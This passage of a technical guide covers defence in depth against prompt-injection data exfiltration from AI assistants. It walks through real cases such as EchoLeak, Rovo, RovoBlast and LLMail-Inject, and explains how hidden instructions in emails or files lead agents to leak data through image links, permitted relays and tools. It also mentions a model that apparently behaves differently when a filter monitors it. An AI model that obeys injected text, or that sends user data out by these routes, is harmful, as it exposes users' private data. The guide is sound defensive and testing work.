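| Patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two models, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. For the patterns and the model, it is about 2. Some actions may be hard for any model to judge, and Yang's estimates attribute 32% to 62% of the overlap to this.

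A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to the chain. When Yang counted referrals as misses, extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern check's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no harmful action that any combination of three models had let through. Yang warns against treating a value near 2 as protection from an attacker who looks for actions that both checks miss.

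Layers can occasionally do better than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest, because one input has to get past all of them. An attacker who encodes the login code to hide it from a secret scanner may make another check more likely to flag the address. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the prompt that defeats one kind of filter is not the one that defeats another. Testing each layer separately therefore can't establish what an attacker would achieve against the whole chain.

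A developer should count layers that fail for different reasons. For each control, the developer writes down a fact about the application that would let an attacker past it. Controls that share a fact count as one layer against that attack.

| Reason for failure | Controls that it can defeat |
|---|---|
| Persuasive wording | Injection classifier, model training, a second model acting as judge |
| A notation that the parser misses | Sanitiser, and the label and address checks on images |
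| A permitted host that passes data on | The sanitiser's host list, the CSP, the egress proxy |
| A secret conveyed by the choice between public addresses | Secret scanner, URL provenance check, user approval |
| A missing or wrong label | Label check |

If the sanitiser and the CSP both allow images from Bing, for example, an attacker can bypass both by relaying data through Bing. If the sanitiser allowed no outside images, the two controls would fail for different reasons.

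### Using EchoLeak's table of defences

*EchoLeak* maps eight defences to six steps of the attack in a matrix. The ticks show the two researchers' judgement of what should work, since the paper's limitations section states that they ran no experiments and the matrix's caption calls the mapping theoretical. The paper nevertheless describes a tick as full coverage "in our tests".

Every step in the matrix has at least three ticks, but some may be for defences a team doesn't have. Crossing those out can reveal weak points. The last column below shows what remains for a team that only tags outside text, restricts the answer's format and sets a strict CSP.

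| Attack step | Defences with a tick | What this team has |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email leads the model to use internal data | Tagging, internal sources only, format restriction, human approval | Tagging, format restriction |
| Email passes the classifier | Tagging, format restriction, human approval | Tagging, format restriction |
| Link passes the sanitiser | Internal sources only, format restriction, URL list, human approval | Format restriction |
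| Image loads automatically | CSP, signed image proxy, human approval | CSP |
| Permitted relay forwards the request | URL list, CSP, signed image proxy | CSP |
| Data leaves without a click | URL list, CSP, signed image proxy, human approval | CSP |

Four of the six steps now each depend on a single control, which for three of them is the CSP. The tick for the relay step is also conditional, because Copilot had a CSP and the Teams relay got past it. The researchers evidently assume a stricter allowlist that excludes such relays. A signed image proxy would give the three steps that rely on the CSP a second control, which would fail for different reasons, such as signing an address that the model wrote.

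The matrix covers one attack on one product, so it has no column for generated files or code sandboxes. A team should draw its own matrix, with a column for every way data can leave its product.

### Exits without a check

Even a control that works can leave parts of a product unprotected if it isn't used everywhere. OpenAI's first URL check, for example, was missing from some of ChatGPT's apps. Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check that replaced it and use it, a problem he had often seen in his own security work.

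Atlassian's assistant Rovo works with Jira, which tracks a team's tasks, and Confluence, which stores its documents. An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that this setting removed the search but left the tool that opens search results available.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opened it without asking for approval. When the user returned to the conversation, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the theft. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave attackers a second way to send data out. After more than two months of follow-up messages, Atlassian had still not fixed the flaws, and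 PromptArmor published them.

Varonis found a separate flaw in Rovo, and Atlassian did fix that one. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a link that put an attacker's instructions into the chat when the victim clicked it. Rovo's research agent could then read company data and send it to an outside site in a single run.

An attacker needs only one unchecked exit, so the mail assistant should send every outside request, including redirects, through the same `send` function. The firewall should let only the proxy behind that function connect to the internet. If a developer then adds a tool and forgets the check, the tool will fail to connect instead of creating an unchecked exit.

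Requests from the user's browser don't pass through the server's proxy, so the server should check each image and link before it sends the answer to any app. Each app still needs its own display rules. The result can differ between exits, but every exit should use the same labels, secret list and address rules.

Each setting should turn off a whole capability rather than a single named feature. A "No outside requests" setting would cover Rovo's search, its page-opening tool and its images. The team should test the setting by turning it on and trying to send data out through each route.

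### What Microsoft, Google and OpenAI publish

The three companies describe similar layers but put the firmest limits in different places. Microsoft combines classifiers with access controls and blocks for known leaks. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers Gemini, and Gavish's *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) adds a central system for its rules. OpenAI starts with source-sink analysis, which looks at where outside text enters and which actions could do harm.

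| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model harder to mislead | Stricter standing instructions and spotlighting | Training on attacks, and reminders placed around the content | Safety training |
| Detecting injections | Prompt Shields classifier | Classifiers that remove hostile content | Monitoring, with little reliance on input filters for sophisticated attacks |
| Images and links | Blocks known image leaks and some untrusted links | Displays no outside images and removes suspicious links | Loads an address automatically only if it is already public |
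| Tools and data | Permissions and sensitivity labels | Policies for tool calls and sequences of tools | Safe URL, and a sandbox that detects unexpected connections |
| The user's part | Approves some actions, such as sending a drafted email | Confirms risky actions and sees a notice when a defence acts | Confirms unverified links or the data that a request would send |
| Responding to attacks | Alerts that security teams can compare with other incidents | Quick changes to central rules | Continuous monitoring, plus Lockdown Mode for users who want stricter limits |

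Google's image rule is the simplest. If the page displays no outside images, a Bing or Teams relay can't receive an image request. OpenAI's rule lets users see public images but depends on the index and on exact matching. Neither rule stops requests that bypass it, as Tenable showed with Gemini's browsing tool.

Google's designs also vary between products. For Workspace Studio, where customers build their own agents, Google lists identity isolation, administrator controls and runtime protections alongside its classifiers. One classifier compares the prompt, context and output to detect whether the agent has drifted from its task.

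These overviews name the layers but don't explain what each one does after a crash or timeout. A customer should ask about this, since Copilot Studio's default would be easy to miss.

### Logs and alerts

The application has to keep its own record of outgoing requests, because the conversation may show nothing unusual, as with Rovo. Each entry should contain the time, the conversation, the program that made the request, the full address, the labels, and the decision at every stage. It should also identify the messages in the prompt, so that an investigator can find the hostile email. *EchoLeak* also recommends logging prompts, sources and outgoing requests, while protecting users' privacy.

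The full address may contain 482913. Removing it would make the log safer but hide what an attacker took. The application can encrypt full addresses, limit who may decrypt them and delete them after a set period.

The most useful alert comes from a late stage that catches something an earlier one should have stopped. If the CSP blocks an outside image in the mail assistant, the sanitiser must have missed it. The user has lost nothing, but an attacker may have found a repeatable bypass, and the CSP is the only remaining obstacle. Without an alert, the sanitiser's failure would go unnoticed until someone also found a relay to get past the CSP.

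Other events deserve attention when they cluster, such as several refused addresses in one conversation, a sudden rise in timeouts, or emails from one sender that precede refusals in many accounts. *EchoLeak* suggests looking for long answers to short requests and bursts of random-looking text. These signs are weaker, so the application should respond to them only by temporarily restricting outside requests.

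Security teams can learn more by combining sources. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to Defender, its security monitoring product, so teams can compare them with other signs of an attack. Copilot Studio logs each exchange with an outside detector. After RovoBlast, Varonis advised organisations to watch for unusual agent runs, although the attack's audit trail looked much like ordinary research.

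### Shutting off an exit

When the team suspects a leak, it should close the exit before it understands the whole attack. The mail assistant needs a separate switch for each exit, outside the model's control. An incident could proceed as follows:

1. Block the exit at the proxy or, for images, in the server's output and the CSP. Force open pages to reload, because a browser applies a new CSP only to pages it loads afterwards.
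2. Stop running and queued tasks, but keep the network block in place in case a cancelled task continues.
3. Quarantine files that the assistant generated recently. In ReLeak, data left up to eight minutes after the conversation ended.
4. Remove the hostile email from retrieval in every mailbox, and hide saved answers that contain the dangerous address.
5. Use the log to find affected users. If a login code may have escaped, end the account's active sessions and have the user change the password, because the outsider may already have logged in.
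6. Repair the flaw, add the attack to the regular tests, and try the exit with harmless data before reopening it.

Google's central Policy Engine suits the first step. Gavish explains that changing its configuration is faster than retraining a model, and that the changes can include text patterns that block a particular attack. Such a pattern is only a temporary measure until the team repairs the cause. But because the engine is central, one wrong setting could weaken every product that uses it.

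Customers can't easily block some data leaks themselves. Rovo customers can't fully remove the assistant, so Varonis recommends disconnecting services it doesn't need and keeping legal, personnel and financial records out of its reach. ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI warns that data may still leave through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques.

### The cost of more layers and a minimum set

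More layers also mean more expense, delay and mistakes. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* acknowledges all three in its advice to businesses, as well as the work of coordinating several teams. If four independent checks each wrongly block 2% of legitimate tasks, together they block nearly 8%. *DefenseComposer* found that some pairs of lightweight defences completed more tasks and used fewer tokens than deeper stacks, and concluded that the number of layers is a poor basis for choosing a stack.

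False confidence is also a danger. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. In 82% of them, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers derived for the call's task. One program, CodeWhale, checked whether a model's reply contained Python code and then ran that code without a sandbox or approval, although its documentation called the feature "sandboxed".

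These are good arguments against adding layers just to have more of them, but they don't justify relying on only one. A sanitiser and a CSP need no extra model calls, and they fail for different reasons. Before adding a more expensive control, a developer should be able to name an attack that gets past the existing controls and that the new one would stop.

A small team building the mail assistant could start with this set:

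1. Leave out page fetching, code execution, file generation and automatic sending.
2. Parse the answer and display only text, headings, lists and code, with no outside images or clickable links.
3. Set a CSP that permits only the application's own site, and check that site for relays and redirects.
4. Refuse all other outgoing connections from the server, except to the mail service and the model's provider. Have the proxy insert the team's own account keys.
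5. Refuse whenever a check fails, log the refusal, and keep a tested switch that cuts off the assistant's access to mail.

The team should also choose a current model that resists injections well, but the other controls must work even if the model follows an injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a stack of defences that all relied on the model. Over 5,000 attacks, the worst leak was much less severe with the full stack than with any single defence, but some leaks still occurred. According to the paper, deterministic output filtering is far more reliable.

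This minimum set gives up convenience, since the user can't click a parcel's tracking link. An injected email can also still make the summary false, or persuade the user to copy an unsafe address into a browser. If the team later adds a feature, it should add the matching control in the same release:

| New feature | Control to add with it |
|---|---|
| Clickable links to outside sites | Links that the application copies from its own records, with the destination shown |
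| Page fetching | URL provenance check and a limit on fetches |
| Sending mail or posting in Slack | Labels that record who may read the data, and approval for exceptions |
| Generated files | Removal of outside links and images from the file, and a block on background requests |
| Code execution | A network block outside the sandbox that also covers name lookups |

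## Testing a layered defence

A tester can check whether the combined controls work by planting a false secret in the mail assistant, attacking the assistant, and seeing whether the secret reaches a server the tester controls. The assistant's reply doesn't reliably show whether data was stolen, because in most of the thefts in *Silent Egress* the user saw a harmless reply. The tester can then repeat the attacks with layers switched off to see which layers the application depends on.

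### Planting a secret and watching the exits

The tester needs a copy of the application with the same settings as the live one, a test mailbox, and a domain that belongs to the tester. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put a bank message with a false login code in the mailbox, and change the code for each run. Six digits can appear in a server log by chance, so also plant a long random string in a file.
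2. List every exit: links, images, link previews, the fetch tool, generated files, sent messages, the code sandbox and name lookups. Include exits that the developer believes are closed.
3. Give each run its own host name under the test domain, and log both web requests and name lookups.
4. Run every task twice, once with an ordinary email in the mailbox and once with a hostile one in its place.
5. Keep the server listening for an hour after the conversation ends.
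6. Count a success only if the server receives the planted secret during the hostile run and not during the ordinary one.

*The Framing Gap* used paired runs like these to make sure that the injection had caused each leak. In *Silent Egress*, 120 runs on harmless pages produced no requests to the collection server, so any request to it was strong evidence of a successful attack. Listening for an hour allows for attacks like ReLeak, in which some data left up to eight minutes after the conversation.

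The tester should identify a leak by its contents, regardless of which machine sent it. In *EchoLeak*, for example, the final request could come from Microsoft's own servers. The log search must also cover encoded copies of the secret and requests that convey it through the choice of address. The tester should separately record any request that reaches the run's host name without the secret, because it shows that data could leave by that route. A script can open links that need a click, and the tester should record those results in a separate column.

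PromptArmor's public test site does the same for link previews, logging each preview request and any data in its address.

### Switching off one layer at a time

With six layers, the tester needs 14 configurations: no layers, each layer alone, the whole chain, and the chain with each layer removed in turn. Testing every combination would take 64. Testing a layer alone shows what it can stop, and testing the chain without it shows what the other layers would miss.

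A tester who removes layers one at a time can miss the value of two layers that back each other up. Suppose the sanitiser and the CSP would each stop the same 40 attacks. Removing only one causes no leaks, so each looks useless, but removing both lets all 40 through. The tester should therefore also remove pairs of layers that protect the same exit.

The result also depends on how the tester switches a layer off. The mail assistant refuses a request when a check fails to run, so stopping the secret scanner would block every request and produce a perfect security score. Instead, the tester should leave the scanner in place and make it always return "allow".

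Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested a gateway that their own research group had built to screen text before an agent's tool calls. One of its stages was a classifier for uncertain cases. Over 25,000 prompts, the number of decisions the classifier seemed to affect depended on the meaning of "off":

| What happened to the classifier's inputs | Decisions that changed |
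|---|---|
| They passed to the rules for allowed text | 674 |
| They stayed unresolved, which usually meant a block | 135 |
| The gateway used its normal fallback for a missing classifier | 12 |
| The classifier always answered "harmless" | 140 |
| The classifier always answered "malicious" | 12 |

The last two rows together show that the classifier's answers could affect only 152 decisions. All 152 concerned attacks, so a perfect classifier could do no better on them than one that called everything malicious. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one changed 16 decisions. The same strong classifier changed 1,015 decisions when the researchers put it in an earlier stage, where it decided which inputs needed further checks. A team could waste a lot of money improving a layer that affects few decisions.

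An early layer can also leave a later one untested. *MutMem* (2026), a study of false information planted in an agent's memory, examined a defence whose final layer was meant to withhold poisoned entries from the model. An earlier layer removed them all first, so the experiment provided no estimate of the final layer's effect.

### Assuming that the model obeys

When a model resists most injections, testing the whole system rarely tests the layers behind the model. When *Silent Egress* tested all its defences together, the model made no attempt to send data in 30 runs. The network rule therefore had nothing to block, although it had stopped every attempt when tested alone.

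The tester can avoid this by replacing the model with a short program that always does what the attacker wants. For the mail assistant, the program would write the false code into an image address in every notation the display accepts, then try each of the other exits. It needs no model calls, so it can run thousands of cases in minutes. If any case gets the code out, the developer has found a gap that doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected email is.

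This run can't measure training or injection classifiers, since it assumes they have failed. Those need the real model and real attack emails.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Leaks divided by attempts |
| Success after k attempts | Share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts leaks |
| Bits leaked | log₂ of the possible secrets before the attack divided by those that remain |
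| Ordinary tasks completed | Share of the user's tasks finished correctly, with and without an attack present |
| False refusals | Legitimate requests refused, divided by all legitimate requests |
| Delay | Extra time on a typical request and on the slowest 5% |

An attacker can be far more likely to succeed in several attempts than in one. *The Framing Gap* tested five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, an older model. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried two of the five would succeed about 82% of the time, and one who tried three about 96%.

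Measuring leakage in bits captures partial leaks. If the outsider learns enough to reduce a million possible codes to 21, the attack has leaked about 15.5 of the code's 19.9 bits, even though the full code never reached the server. *Silent Egress* instead reports how often a fragment of the secret appeared within the first k requests. That share can't fall as k grows, yet the paper reports a drop from 26.3% for one request to 15.8% for three. Its figures for split secrets, including the 73% reduction in leakage, are therefore unreliable.

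The tester should check why an ordinary task failed before blaming a layer. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports nine tasks that an agent completed less reliably with a defence switched on. The defence had removed necessary information in two of them. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake.

### How many tries are enough

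If none of n independent tries leaks, the true leak rate p could still be above zero. A common upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 test attacks produce no leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is about 1%. At a 1% leak rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

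| Tries without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible | Chance that one of 100 emails succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1% |

Some papers use a more cautious interval. *The Framing Gap* gives a limit of 1.9% for zero leaks in 200 tries, where this formula gives 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and resemble the attacks the application will face. Three hundred copies of one email with a few words changed are closer to one try than to 300. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped near-identical prompts before calculating their uncertainty, which reduced 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups. Attackers also don't choose emails at random, so even 30,000 clean tries are weak evidence about a kind of attack the tester didn't include.

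Small samples make it hard to compare layers. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) ran each of several attack wordings 20 times and could not statistically distinguish success rates between 25% and 75%. Results also vary when an identical test is repeated. One test in *The Framing Gap* produced 51 leaks in 160 attempts on one occasion and 64 on another.

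A tester who uses the same emails in every configuration can count only the cases where the outcome changed. In the gateway study, the classifier that always answered "malicious" changed 12 decisions out of 25,000, all for the better. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of all 12 being in the same direction would have been about 1 in 2,000.

### AgentDojo and why fixed attacks mislead

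Researchers most often test these defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, on the AgentDojo benchmark. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office with mail and files. It combines ordinary tasks with injected ones in more than 900 ways. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated data for signs that the agent carried out the injected task, such as sending a message or moving money.

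Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in the scoring. Some injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not complete the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks also counted a task as failed when the agent had sent the right message plus an extra one. Correcting these faults raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

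They then tested two layers on GPT-4o. A request filter removed unnecessary private data from tool requests, and a result filter rewrote the tools' output to remove any suspicious instructions. Both filters used a language model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Request filter | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
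| Result filter | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

By these figures, adding the request filter to the result filter reduces the ordinary work completed by 16 percentage points and stops no more attacks, but the attacks tested were weak. When the researchers disguised injections as trustworthy data and had a language model revise the failed ones ten times, the attack success rate against the result filter on the Slack tasks rose from zero to 30.0%. Their main results for this stronger attack don't include both filters together, so the request filter might still have helped once the result filter began to miss injections.

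A fixed set of attacks is therefore only a first check, because developers can adjust a filter until it recognises the published wording, while attackers keep changing theirs. AutoDojo, the adaptive benchmark from Ma and colleagues, extends AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, by using a language model to rewrite the attacks for each defence. Besides weakening PIGuard, this raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier.

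A low attack success rate can also come from the model's own resistance. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, so any layer tested on that model would have looked excellent. Testers should always report the undefended result beside the others.

Test results also depend on the choice of user tasks. Ma and colleagues found that adapted attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had let outside content determine the action. For the mail assistant, tests that only cover requests for summaries would miss the risk in a request such as "do everything on the list Anna sent me".

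### Microsoft's mail-assistant challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the running example. Microsoft researchers and others built a simulated mail assistant and invited the public to attack it by email. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences missed it, and the model called an email-sending tool with exactly the right contents. Each of the challenge's four scenarios had its own fixed user request, such as to summarise the two most recent emails. In the fourth, the attacker had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

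The organisers told participants which defences they faced and at which step each attempt failed. They withheld the standing instructions, the exact markers around untrusted text and the names of the tools. An outsider emailing a real assistant would normally get much less feedback.

This table gives the results for the profit-forecast scenario on GPT-4o-mini in the first phase. It counts teams because some teams made many more attempts than others.

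| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activations | 44.0% |
| A language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All four | 16.6% |

Stacking the four defences clearly helped, but the combined failure rate was about four times the 4.4% expected if they had failed independently (the product of their individual rates). This comparison is rough because the same teams did not attempt every version. Still, a team skilled enough to beat one defence was probably more likely to beat the others.

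The defences also differed in how many attempts it took to beat them. Across all scenarios, teams that beat the text classifier needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These averages omit teams that never succeeded. An automated attacker could make 506 attempts with little effort if it got the same feedback as the teams.

Attacks that evaded detection were less effective. The model called the mail tool in about 19% of the attempts that a defence detected, but only 4% of those that escaped detection. Wording subtle enough to get past a filter is often too subtle to control the model. This is one reason a layered defence can be harder to beat than tests of each layer alone would suggest.

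In the second phase, nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had strengthened several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. They later replayed collected attacks on other models. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had failed less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks but failed 32% of the time against these attacks. GPT-5 failed 22.8% of the time.

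### Other studies of stacked defences

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), adding layers lowered the attack success rate. The rate was 38.6% with the best single layer, 22.4% with the best pair and 11.3% with all three. Even 11.3% would be far too high for a product that anyone can email.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested a stack of defences with and without its output filter, which blocked any answer that repeated text from the chatbot's standing instructions. With every defence on, none of 5,000 attacks extracted a secret or any other recognisable part of those instructions. With only the filter removed, 23 attacks did. The filter alone also had no recorded leaks, so the other layers made no measurable difference while it was on.

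That perfect result covers only plain text. The filter and the scoring program checked only for exact copies, so an answer containing an encoded secret would have passed the filter and counted as safe, as the paper acknowledges. A collection server avoids this problem only if the tester decodes what arrives. Several of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

*Silent Egress* tested each defence in 30 runs on a small open model. The undefended model sent the data every time. Stricter standing instructions reduced the rate to 67%, marking outside text made no difference, and the two together reduced it to 57%. A list of permitted domains stopped every attempt, but the attacker's domain was not on the list, and no test relayed the data through a permitted domain.

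When only a filter for random-looking parameters was switched on, the model stopped trying to send data. This result is harder to interpret because such a filter acts after the model has written its request. The paper suggests that the model avoids these parameters when something monitors them, but doesn't explain how monitoring would affect what the model writes. The run therefore doesn't show that the filter works.

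Most of these studies measure what the model or a filter does, and few would detect a leak through the user's browser:

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Does it measure a network request? |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Egress* | A request reaches the collection server | Yes, on a local test system |
| PromptArmor | A link preview reaches the test site | Yes, from real messaging apps |
| *The Framing Gap* | The secret appears in a recorded tool call or the reply | No, in the main tests |
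| Abdelnabi and colleagues | The model makes the right simulated tool call undetected | No |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | The agent carries out the injected task in a simulation | No |
| *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* | Text from the standing instructions appears in the answer | No |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | The gateway lets a malicious prompt through | No |

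A CSP would not improve a score on AgentDojo, because the benchmark has no browser that loads images. The benchmark would not reveal a Bing relay either. Developers can use such benchmarks to choose a model or an injection filter, but they have to test the routes by which data can leave their own product.

### Testing every release

A new feature can create another way for data to leak even if the existing defences still work. Antipov notes that Copilot's new abilities as an agent gave ReLeak more channels. A test written for EchoLeak would have covered images but not generated files or code execution.

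The program that simulates an obedient model is fast enough to run on every build, together with every attack that has ever worked. Developers should run the slower tests with a real model after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the Markdown parser or the list of permitted hosts. Before releasing a new feature, they should add it to the list of ways data can leave the application.

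Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also propose an automatic check for layers that no longer contribute to the defence. It compares each version of the defence with one in which the layer always gives the same answer, and raises an alarm if the real layer does no better. They tested it on a simulated chain after deliberately breaking the rule that lets harmless text through. The check found the fault in all 42 cases, while a comparison of overall results found it in 20. When a classifier itself had become less accurate, the fault was easier to find by measuring its accuracy directly.

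Having AI agents write and revise the attacks, as ReLeak's finders did, makes it practical to repeat the adaptive part of the test. The developer should report to the agents whether the planted secret reached the server, so that they search for a way through the whole chain instead of only past the classifier.

The search also has to run long enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the automated attacker made ten attempts per round and built on the five most successful. When security rules were placed at both ends of the prompt, 0.4% of attempts had leaked something after 25 rounds, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, the worst score was 0.95. Most defences that failed leaked little until a sudden breakthrough, so scores that stay low in a short test are weak evidence that a defence works. Results should include the number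 of attempts and the attacking model, because a better attacker may need fewer attempts.

If the developer repairs the flaws or retrains a classifier on the attacks found, the next test needs a new search for attacks. Replaying the old ones would show only whether the changes stop them.

### What outside testers need to see

An outside tester with only an ordinary account can show that an attack works, but will struggle to explain why one fails. For example, no attack on ChatGPT succeeded in *The Framing Gap*, but the researchers could not tell which defence had stopped the attacks.

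For a full test, the developer should provide a copy of the product with its real network rules, a list of its exits and layers, and the decision each layer makes on the tester's own runs. Testers also need to be able to hold a layer's decision fixed and to replace the model with the obedient program. They should still run some attacks without this information, to learn how far an ordinary outsider would get.

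Testers should report how they switched off each layer and what happened to the text it would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 published layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their value. Only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the affected inputs, and none had been tested with a layer's answer fixed. The two researchers also ask developers to report how much of the traffic reaching a layer consists of attacks, and how many harmless inputs the layer could let through.
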